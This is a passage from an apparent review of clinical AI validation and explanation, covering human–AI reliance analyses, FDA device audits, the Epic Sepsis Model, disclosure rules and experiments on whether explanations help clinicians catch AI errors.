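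Guo and colleagues separate these effects. In the first version of the example, clinicians accept the AI's answer in 2,700 of the 3,250 disagreements. An ideal chooser who also had to accept 2,700 would take all 2,125 right answers and only 575 wrong ones, and would score 90.5%. They call the drop from 96.25% to 90.5% reliance loss, which comes from accepting too often. The further drop to 86.25% is discrimination loss, which comes from accepting wrong answers in place of right ones.

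They reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions (discrimination loss), and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw heat maps. This is odd, because an accuracy figure is the same for every review. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, suggest that such a figure can still help if it leads people to make better use of their own knowledge. However, the hotel experiment is a poor example of people and AI working well together, because always following the AI would have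 beaten the participants in every condition.

### Why explanations may fail to separate right from wrong

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the system's inputs and knows exactly how inputs and outputs relate to the disease. A perfect validation study would provide roughly that knowledge of how they relate. Software computes the explanation from the inputs and the output, so it contains no information about the patient beyond what is in the inputs. Real doctors overlook measurements and misjudge how much each one matters, so an explanation can help by drawing attention to something they missed.

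Whether an explanation helps doctors depends on how much they are missing. Guo and colleagues tested this on hospital records and chest X-rays, using a hypothetical decision about whether to perform a biopsy. Making the best use of the records and images improved the expected result by about 25% over treating everyone alike, so there was plenty to gain. But the explanations, which included SHAP scores and similar past patients, contained little useful information beyond what the radiologists' reports already reflected. Most of the benefit would have to come from doctors taking a second, better look at the images and records.

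Feature attributions can also mislead doctors. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure differs with age, so a good model uses age to work out whether a reading is unusual. SHAP and several other popular methods then assign importance to age. A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with the disease might think the model is faulty and overrule a correct output. Haufe and colleagues show that the same problem affects simple linear models, whose weights anyone can read.

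### Shared mistakes and private information

It is generous to assume that errors are independent, because clinicians and AI systems often look at the same X-ray or blood test, and an unusual case may mislead both. The next table keeps their accuracies at 75% and 85% and changes only how often they are wrong together. The last column uses the same explanation as before, with acceptance rates of 90% and 70%.

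| Both wrong | Disagreements | AI right when they disagree | Perfect choice | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 62.5% | 100% | 87% |
| 3.75% (independent) | 32.5% | 65.4% | 96.25% | 86.25% |
| 10% | 20% | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| 15% | 10% | 100% | 85% | 84% |

Always following the AI gives 85% accuracy in every row. As shared errors increase, explanations have less to correct, and in the last row the clinician is never right when she disagrees with the AI, so overruling it is always a mistake. A hospital cannot tell which row describes it from the two accuracy figures alone. It needs to know how the AI and its clinicians did on the same patients.

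Agreement between a doctor and an AI is also less informative when both rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, and two independent flags raise the chance to 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will be far too confident.

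In the model that Amin and colleagues build, the benefit of AI assistance is the value of what the AI adds to the doctor's own information, minus a penalty for how badly she combines the two. If the AI mostly uses evidence she lacks, she benefits even if she counts some evidence twice. If their evidence overlaps moderately, a weak AI makes her decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. If it overlaps heavily, it is best for either the doctor or the AI to decide alone. The AI's accuracy when tested by itself does not show which of these cases applies.

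A clinician can better judge a prediction when she has relevant information that the AI system lacks. Suppose the sepsis doctor knows that her patient's blood pressure is always low, and the score does not use past readings. She has good reason to discount the 76%, and she could not have got that reason from an average. This may be the best case for explaining each prediction, because a chart showing that blood pressure added 10 points gives her a rough idea of how much to discount.

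There is some evidence that clinicians have such information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. The history brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the combined opinion of five specialists, which the study used to judge accuracy. The AI's probabilities did not help on average, even though the AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of the AI and the radiologists would have reached 0.88.

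Before starting, these radiologists saw figures on the AI's performance and 50 examples of its output, in effect a validation statement. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists still gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading of the same image. The experiment had no group without the performance figures, so it can't show whether the figures made any difference.

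An explanation could try to address this by showing where the AI has information that the user lacks. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested this with 421 people who guessed house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Their average error fell by 5.96 percentage points with the estimate alone, 5.88 with ordinary SHAP scores added, and 6.94 when the display also highlighted features that people had not used well. The researchers had disguised two of the features so that only the AI could use them properly, which made this close to an ideal test. They also found that chest X-ray models and radiologists' reports each contained information that the other lacked, which suggests that a medical version might be worth trying.

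### Information between an average and an explanation

A hospital can also give clinicians more specific performance information without explaining each prediction, for example by reporting accuracy by subgroup. Suppose the AI's overall accuracy of 85% combines 87% for most patients with 67% for the tenth who have kidney disease. A clinician who is right 75% of the time in both groups should use her own judgment for patients with kidney disease and follow the AI for the rest. This raises accuracy by 8 points for patients with kidney disease, but only to 85.8% overall because the group is small.

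This requires enough test patients in each subgroup. With 50, a measured accuracy of 67% could reflect a true value from the mid-50s to the high 70s, so the clinician can't tell whether the AI is better or worse than she is. With 500, the range narrows to roughly 63% to 71%. She also needs to know her own accuracy in the subgroup, since patients who are hard for the AI may be hard for her too. And a patient belongs to many subgroups at once. If the AI does well for women and badly for people with kidney disease, neither figure is enough to decide what to do about a woman with kidney disease.

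Calibrated probabilities are more specific still. Suppose the AI gives its answer with 95% confidence for 60% of patients and 70% confidence for the rest, and both figures are accurate. Its average accuracy is still 85%. A clinician who is right 75% of the time in both groups can follow the AI when its confidence is 95%, decide for herself when it is 70%, and be right 87% of the time overall. That is more accurate than using the explanation in the earlier example, and she does not have to judge anyone's reasoning.

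The validation has to check calibration among patients like hers. A score calibrated at a hospital where 35% of patients have sepsis will be too high at one where only 10% do. If nothing else differs between the two hospitals, a reading of 76% should be about 40% at the second. Staff can correct this if they have a sample of local predictions and outcomes.

Even perfect calibration doesn't tell a doctor when to overrule the AI. Suppose the AI gives 100 patients an 80% chance of sepsis, and 80 of them have it. The doctor agrees that 75 of the patients have sepsis, and 70 of those do. Of the 25 she disagrees about, only 10 do. The AI is perfectly calibrated, yet it is right in only 40% of the disagreements. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a general version of this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities from a human and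 an AI into a yes-or-no answer will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

The theorem's one exception is that it is always safe to defer to someone who is certain and calibrated. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes, such as a score based on another patient's blood test. Anything more ambitious needs evidence that the errors are independent, or data on how the human and the AI perform together. Ordinary validation studies of the AI alone provide neither.

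A third option is abstention, where the system gives no answer when its confidence is low. In the example with two levels of confidence, an AI that gave no answer for the less certain 40% of patients would produce the same 87%, without relying on clinicians to ignore its weaker answers. This may matter in practice, because Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI's probabilities helped radiologists when it was confident that a finding was absent, but made their judgments worse when it was uncertain. They estimate that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. One of their co-authors, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the physician Eric Topol wrote an editorial, announced by the Radiological Society of North America, RSNA (2025), calling for a clear separation of roles between AI systems and radiologists.

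Researchers validating an AI system that abstains on some cases have to report how often it answers as well as how often its answers are right. The AI in the example could truthfully be advertised as 95% accurate, even though it gives no answer for two patients in five. Researchers also have to measure how well clinicians do on the cases the AI leaves to them, because if clinicians are right on only 65% of those cases, it would have been better to let the AI answer.

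*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested several such arrangements with people checking whether statements were true. The best one let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to people. Showing people the AI's probability for those cases made no detectable difference. When people had to make every decision themselves, a three-level signal (likely false, uncertain, likely true) worked about as well as exact probabilities. The AI was GPT-4o. For the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers estimated that the best arrangement would barely improve on letting the AI decide everything. However, the participants were members of the public with a search engine, and had nothing comparable to the clinical history that helped the radiologists.

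## What the record behind the word "validated" contains, and what users must be told

All of these calculations start from measured figures. A doctor who hears only that a tool is validated, or authorized by the FDA, does not have those figures, and for many tools she could not find them if she looked.

### Audits of authorized devices

In 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reviewed the public records of 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorized since 1995. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) reports that developers had tested 148 of the devices prospectively, on data gathered for the study, and 144 retrospectively, on existing records. Only 22, about 4%, had gone through a randomized trial. The researchers found no clinical validation data for 226 devices, or 43%, according to MedTech Dive. (These categories add up to more than 521 because they overlap; the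 randomized trials are probably among the 148 prospective tests.) For some of the 226, developers had used "phantom images", which Cosmos' *AI medical devices often aren't based on real patient data* describes as computer-generated pictures that do not come from real patients.

A gap in the public record can mean that a company ran no clinical test, or that it ran one and the published summary leaves it out. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices authorized by August 2024 and counted 505 with a clinical performance study, 218 without one, and 180 for which the information is missing. An earlier analysis of the FDA's list, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that most of the studies were retrospective and only 2% were randomized trials.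 Fewer than a third gave separate results by sex, and only a quarter by age, so a doctor treating an 80-year-old woman usually can't look up how a device performed on patients like her.

The newest audit, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,357 devices authorized by December 5, 2025. The researchers could link only 34 of them to a registered trial. Of those trials, 28 measured accuracy or another stand-in for benefit, three measured things like workflow, and three measured patient outcomes. In radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the devices, they found three trials of any kind.

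These counts are probably too low. The researchers found the trials mainly through registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed many trials that the summaries don't list. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues had found 22 randomized trials among far fewer devices. But even if the number of devices tested for their effect on patients were ten times higher, it would be 30 out of 1,357, or about 2%.

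Ren and colleagues report that companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study, compared with 2.6% of devices with one and 7.2% of those with missing information. Much of this difference may come from the type of product, since companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software. After adjusting for such factors, Ren and colleagues estimate that a typical device has a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy, because a tool that works as designed but is often wrong may stay on the market for years.

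A doctor who knows only that the FDA has authorized a device should therefore assume only a slightly better than even chance that its public record includes a clinical study, and a few percent chance that it includes a randomized trial. Experiments can test whether the label changes her decisions anyway.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known dispute over a validation claim concerns a tool that the FDA did not review before hospitals used it. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model inside its software in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on. Hekler and Buettner list the model as exempt from premarket review. It shows what can go wrong without clearance, though Abulibdeh and colleagues mention it as an example of problems with cleared devices. Hospitals had Epic's own figures, an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

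Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported the AUROC of 0.63 mentioned earlier. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations, or about 70 in every 1,000. The model flagged about 180 patients in every 1,000, and only about 23 of them had sepsis. Flagging 180 patients at random would have caught about 13.

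Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic's definition used billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not what matters to a hospital or its patients. Both sets of figures could therefore be correct. A doctor who read "AUROC 0.76 to 0.83" would naturally assume that the model predicted sepsis as she would diagnose it, and the number alone would not show her how Epic had defined it.

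The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's measured accuracy came from predicting what its users already knew. In other hospitals' tests, its AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

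Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version replaced one fixed formula with a model that each hospital trains on its own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 across three sites. The first outside test at several health systems was *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026), which followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The researchers cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic staff as their source for the company's figures. To compare the sites, they set each one's cutoff at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

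| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and this time the developer's figures were about right. But a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth, even though every site had tuned the model to its own patients. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the most reliable alerts, because sepsis is rarer there. The last row of the table covers patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that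 period, so the figures don't apply to some of the fastest-moving cases.

Another limitation of the AUROCs in the table is that they reflect whether the model's score crossed the cutoff at any point before sepsis began, while a doctor looking at a single score wants to know whether sepsis is coming soon. When Wong and colleagues tested how well each individual score predicted sepsis in the next four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the cutoff were followed by sepsis in that time.

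The researchers advise hospitals to validate the model locally and to silence repeated alerts. Despite better evidence, more than 100 organizations still had the old version in August 2025, according to Epic, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

### Why results change with place and time

Epic's critics could have found similar problems in many other models. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why nobody should call a model "validated" without qualification, however well it did in one external test.

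Patients differ from place to place. In a study of ovarian tumors at 17 centers, 26% of patients at cancer centers had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% elsewhere. Researchers tested a model of COVID-19 deaths in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. In a new group of patients, the researchers would expect anything from 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted. A hospital that knew only the average would not know whether to adjust the model's predicted risks up or down.

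Measurements differ too. One team trained a model to detect hip fractures on X-rays and got an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when the team compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, weight, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when the team also matched them on factors such as scanner make and the urgency of the order. Much of the model's apparent performance probably came from information about how the hospital had handled the patient. Clinicians' judgments can vary as much as a model's results. In a study of ovarian tumors with 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted.

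Finally, medicine changes. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers tracked its performance across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |

The predictions went from about 1.4 to 2.7 times the true rate. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so anyone monitoring only that figure would have seen nothing wrong. Calibration usually fails first when a model moves to a new place or gets old.

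A useful model can make itself appear less accurate. If doctors treat high-risk patients sooner and prevent some deaths, the model's predictions will look too high. If a hospital then recalibrates the model on the new data, it may underestimate the risk to similar patients who don't get early treatment, which resembles the mistake about asthma and pneumonia.

The title of the 2023 article is stronger than its argument. Van Calster and colleagues agree that good results from dozens of varied sites would be important and reassuring, though they would not guarantee good results at the next site. A paper on statistical methods, *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, likewise accepts that nobody can validate a model for everywhere at once. Its framework involves specifying precisely where and how people will use a model and estimating performance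 for that setting. On this view, calling a model "validated" is incomplete without the place, the period, the kind of patient and the definition of the outcome. Epic's first figures would have misled fewer people if they had come with the definition of the outcome.

The practical advice is to test a model locally before using it and to keep checking it afterwards, which is easier for large hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. Michigan saw 1,345 sepsis cases in four months. A hospital with 5,000 visits a year and MetroHealth's rate of sepsis would need most of a year to reach 100, and by then some of the data would be old. Small hospitals will probably have to pool their results or borrow figures from a similar hospital.

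### What disclosure rules ask for

Developers know far more than users about how their tools were tested, and American and European rules have tried in different ways to make developers share that knowledge. Some rules require validation evidence, and others require reasons for individual outputs.

| Rule | Validation evidence | Reasons for individual outputs |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Yes | Yes |
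| US health-IT certification (until December 28, 2026) | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Yes | Only a description of any ability to explain outputs |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Enough to understand the system's limits | Enough to interpret its outputs |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, for affected people and certain uses |

### The FDA's test of independent review

American law treats decision-support software as a medical device unless it meets four criteria. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, like a diagnosis or a blood result. It must support a health professional's decision without dictating it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA does not regulate products that meet all four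 criteria as devices, so a developer whose software meets the first three can avoid an FDA check of its validation evidence by showing users that evidence and the software's reasoning.

The FDA revised its interpretation on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, and corrected the text on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the lack of public comment unusual for changes of this size. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a developer should identify the intended users and patients and explain which inputs the software needs. It should describe in plain language how it built and tested the algorithm, on what data, and with what results. This description should include any groups of patients in whom performance is untested or varies a lot. Each output should also come with relevant facts about the patient,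 including any missing or unexpected values. These recommendations do not bind developers, who may satisfy the law in other ways.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads a woman's records after her annual mammogram and lists options for follow-up. The developer tells doctors that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and summarizes the algorithm's performance. The FDA says that this is not enough, for three reasons. Doctors can't tell which items from the record the program considers. They can't tell whether the developer tested the algorithm on separate cases, or how those cases were spread across sites, ethnic groups and levels of breast density. And they don't see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations." The second reason concerns validation and the third concerns explanation, so a developer that provided only one of them would still not satisfy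 the FDA.

The FDA does not say how a developer should prove that the variables it lists drove the output, so the kind of explanation that Babic and colleagues call ersatz might meet the agency's recommendations.

The exemption does not cover urgent decisions. For example, the FDA treats software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a device, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for an alert. It also says that time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the January revision moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the overall approach, and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". In the FDA's examples, software that estimates a patient's future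 risk of a heart attack from a few ordinary measurements can escape enforcement, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours cannot.

For urgent decisions, the FDA holds that an explanation nobody has time to read can't replace an outside check of the evidence, which is close to the Validation View. The argument seems sound, but the rule has not been applied to every product it describes. Hekler and Buettner describe Epic's sepsis alert, which runs in hundreds of hospitals, as exempt. It is hard to see how it can be, when the FDA uses sepsis alerts as an example of software that is not exempt.

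The January revision also loosened the rules for slower decisions. The FDA treats software that gives one specific answer, rather than a list of options, as failing the third criterion. It now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include recommending a single antibiotic and estimating the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant. A doctor's own reading of the developer's material may be the only independent check on these tools before she uses them.

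### The rise and repeal of the US model card

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. For about two years, the United States has required a similar document for predictive tools in health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software, introduced the requirement. Providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare payment program, so developers have a strong reason to comply.

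The Biden administration introduced the rule in 2023, and it took effect at the start of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. Developers that supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software had to manage its risks and list its "source attributes". Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) says these included the tool's intended use, its target patients and users, known risks, the nature of the training data, and the process used for external validation. This information describes the system as a whole, so a hospital could learn where a sepsis model had been tested, but not why it gave today's patient a 76% risk.

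In December 2025, ONC proposed to "fully remove" the model-card requirements as part of a plan to cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* presents the plan as a way to reduce burden and cost. After receiving more than 6,400 comments, ONC dropped many of the cuts. The final rule removes 14 criteria and keeps all those on privacy and security, but it still removes the model-card requirements. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule ends every source-attribute requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026.

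Developers may still have to disclose some of the same facts. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises them to check their customer contracts, any applicable FDA requirements, and nondiscrimination law. A large hospital system can require a model card in its contract. A small clinic that accepts the vendor's standard terms has less power to do so and is less able to run its own validation study.

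### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes most healthcare AI as high-risk, and Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. According to Hekler and Buettner, these instructions cover the system's accuracy and limitations, its known risks, its performance for specific groups of patients, the input data it needs, and its technical capabilities for explaining outputs. Article 13 therefore mainly requires developers to disclose validation evidence. They must describe any ability the system has to explain its outputs, but they don't have to provide an explanation with each output.

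Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who supervise them can understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Explaining each prediction can help with this, but so can well-presented error rates or a warning about unfamiliar patients. Article 14 comes closest to making appropriate reliance a goal because it addresses what users are able to do, though it does not set a test for whether they succeed.

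Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision, not the clinician, a right to reasons. Someone who believes that a decision based on a high-risk system has significantly harmed her can ask the organization using the system for a clear explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision. The woman in Bjerring and Busch's example probably could not use this right to ask why the software recommended removing both breasts, because it covers only the uses listed in one of the Act's annexes. Those uses include the triage of emergency patients, but most diagnostic and treatment software is high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, not because it is on that list.

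Under the Act as passed in 2024, the duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

### The Model Facts label

The best-known design for giving clinicians such information is the Model Facts label, which a team at Duke University published in 2020. It is a single page based on medicine labels, and the team filled it in for Duke's own sepsis model.

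| Part of the label | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Heading | The model's name, hospital, version, and dates of approval and last update |
| Summary | What the model predicts, from which data, and who developed it |
| Mechanism | The outcome and form of the output, the target patients, how often the model runs, its inputs, where and when the training data come from, and the type of model |
| Validation and performance | How common the condition was, the AUROC, the positive predictive value at a fixed sensitivity, and the sensitivity at a fixed predictive value, with separate lines for different test populations |
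| Uses and directions | The expected benefit, the intended patients and use, suitable ways to act on the output, and what to do before adopting the model |
| Warnings | Risks, unsuitable settings and uses, limits on generalizing, and when to stop using the model |
| Other information | The definition of the outcome and references to related studies and trials |

The label addresses several of the complaints in this section. It shows how common sepsis was in the test population and how the team defined it, and it includes directions for a new hospital to test the model on its own patients first. It also warns against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because the team did not train or test it there.

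The warnings also include a line called "clinical rationale". For the sepsis model, it states that the model is not interpretable and gives no reasons for a high score, and that users must weigh the score against what else they know about the patient. The label thus reports the model's validation and discloses the lack of an explanation, but a doctor can't tell from it whether a particular score rests on a faulty blood pressure reading.

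The Duke team published a design for the label but no test of whether clinicians read it, understand it or make better decisions with it. A page with this many entries might go unread in an emergency department. The FDA seems aware of this risk, since it tells developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading users. It also says some developers may need to run usability tests.

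ONC gave a lack of demonstrated clinical utility as one reason for proposing to drop its model cards, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. That is weak evidence that the cards were useless, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year. Hospital staff who choose which tools to buy could also use the cards. The American Hospital Association, whose members make those decisions, asked ONC to keep the requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. A committee with a month to compare two sepsis models has more time to read a card than a doctor with a deteriorating patient.

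## Experiments that add an explanation to the prediction

The Duke team published no test of its label, but researchers have run many experiments on explanations. Typically, the same clinicians judge some patients with an AI's prediction alone and others with a prediction and an explanation, or separate groups of clinicians see one or the other. Researchers can then estimate the explanation's effect by comparing the results of the two conditions. Comparing explained predictions with no AI is less informative, because most of the improvement may come from the predictions.

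Some well-known experiments can't show whether an explanation leads to appropriate reliance, because the AI's advice was always right or the task had no agreed right answer.

### Heat maps, arrows and lists of measurements

On average, heat maps seem to add little to a prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map added, but the second rise could be due to chance.

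*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a clearer gain. The 76 dermatologists averaged a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Explanations improved the performance of 34 dermatologists, but worsened that of 20 and made no difference to the other 22.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found similar variation among nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician, who estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. The participants judged 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone at first, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation that matched parts of the image to similar-looking parts of training images.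 Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 with the explanation, though the last improvement could again be chance. With explanations, six people's errors fell by up to 7.1 days and four people's rose by up to 4.6 days. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would probably have been most accurate if they had used its estimates unchanged.

No estimate in this task is exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues defined appropriate reliance by comparing the AI's estimate with the participant's own first estimate. A decision was appropriate if she moved toward the AI's estimate when it was closer to the truth than hers, and did not when it was further away. Without explanations, 65.8% of decisions were appropriate, compared with 69.2% with them, a difference that could also be due to chance. The neurosurgeons and the sonographers both saw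 the explanations last, so practice may account for some of these small gains.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, reduced this problem by varying the order of the conditions. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some patients' records with no added information, some with the doses other doctors had given in similar cases, some with an AI's suggested doses, and some with the AI's suggested doses and an explanation. The AI's suggestions shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose without them, compared with 85 ml when an explanation was added. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with and without an explanation.

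One possible reason is that the explanation did not address the doctors' decision. The system sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and suggests doses for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. A doctor could see why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why patients in that group should get the suggested dose. Several participants also said the listed measurements made little physiological sense. Because experts do not agree on the right dose in sepsis, the experiment could measure how much the AI influenced doctors but not whether they were right to follow it.

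Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that explanations helped, but all the advice in their study was correct. They asked 223 American and Canadian physicians to diagnose patients from chest X-rays. Some participants read that the advice came from an AI with a performance record "on par with experts in the field". The others read the same about a human radiologist. On half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that had determined the diagnosis. The arrows raised the accuracy of internists and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists gained less, perhaps because they were already doing well, and their 3.4-point gain could be due to chance.

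The gain for non-specialists could be useful, because they often have to read X-rays at night, when no radiologist is available. But the advice in this experiment was always correct, so the arrows may have improved accuracy by helping physicians see the disease or just by making them more willing to agree. Gaube and colleagues expected that their participants would have accepted wrong advice too, since physicians in their earlier experiment often had. The arrows were also unusually good explanations, because a senior radiologist placed them and six others tested the material. Heat maps from software often mark the wrong area.

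### When the AI is wrong

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a direct test of whether explanations reveal that an AI is faulty. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants made diagnoses for patients who had acute respiratory failure. The AI rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations and 231 did not.

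Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the team had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-ray. For the model biased by age, they could highlight areas of low bone density, which is common in old people but is not a sign of pneumonia. Without AI, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to or subtracted from that figure.

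| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the accurate model raised it, and the heat maps prevented very little of the drop. The figure of −9.1 comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which cites it in a passage on the "counterproductive effects of transparency". But accuracy fell slightly further without the heat maps, so the explanations did not make matters worse in this experiment.

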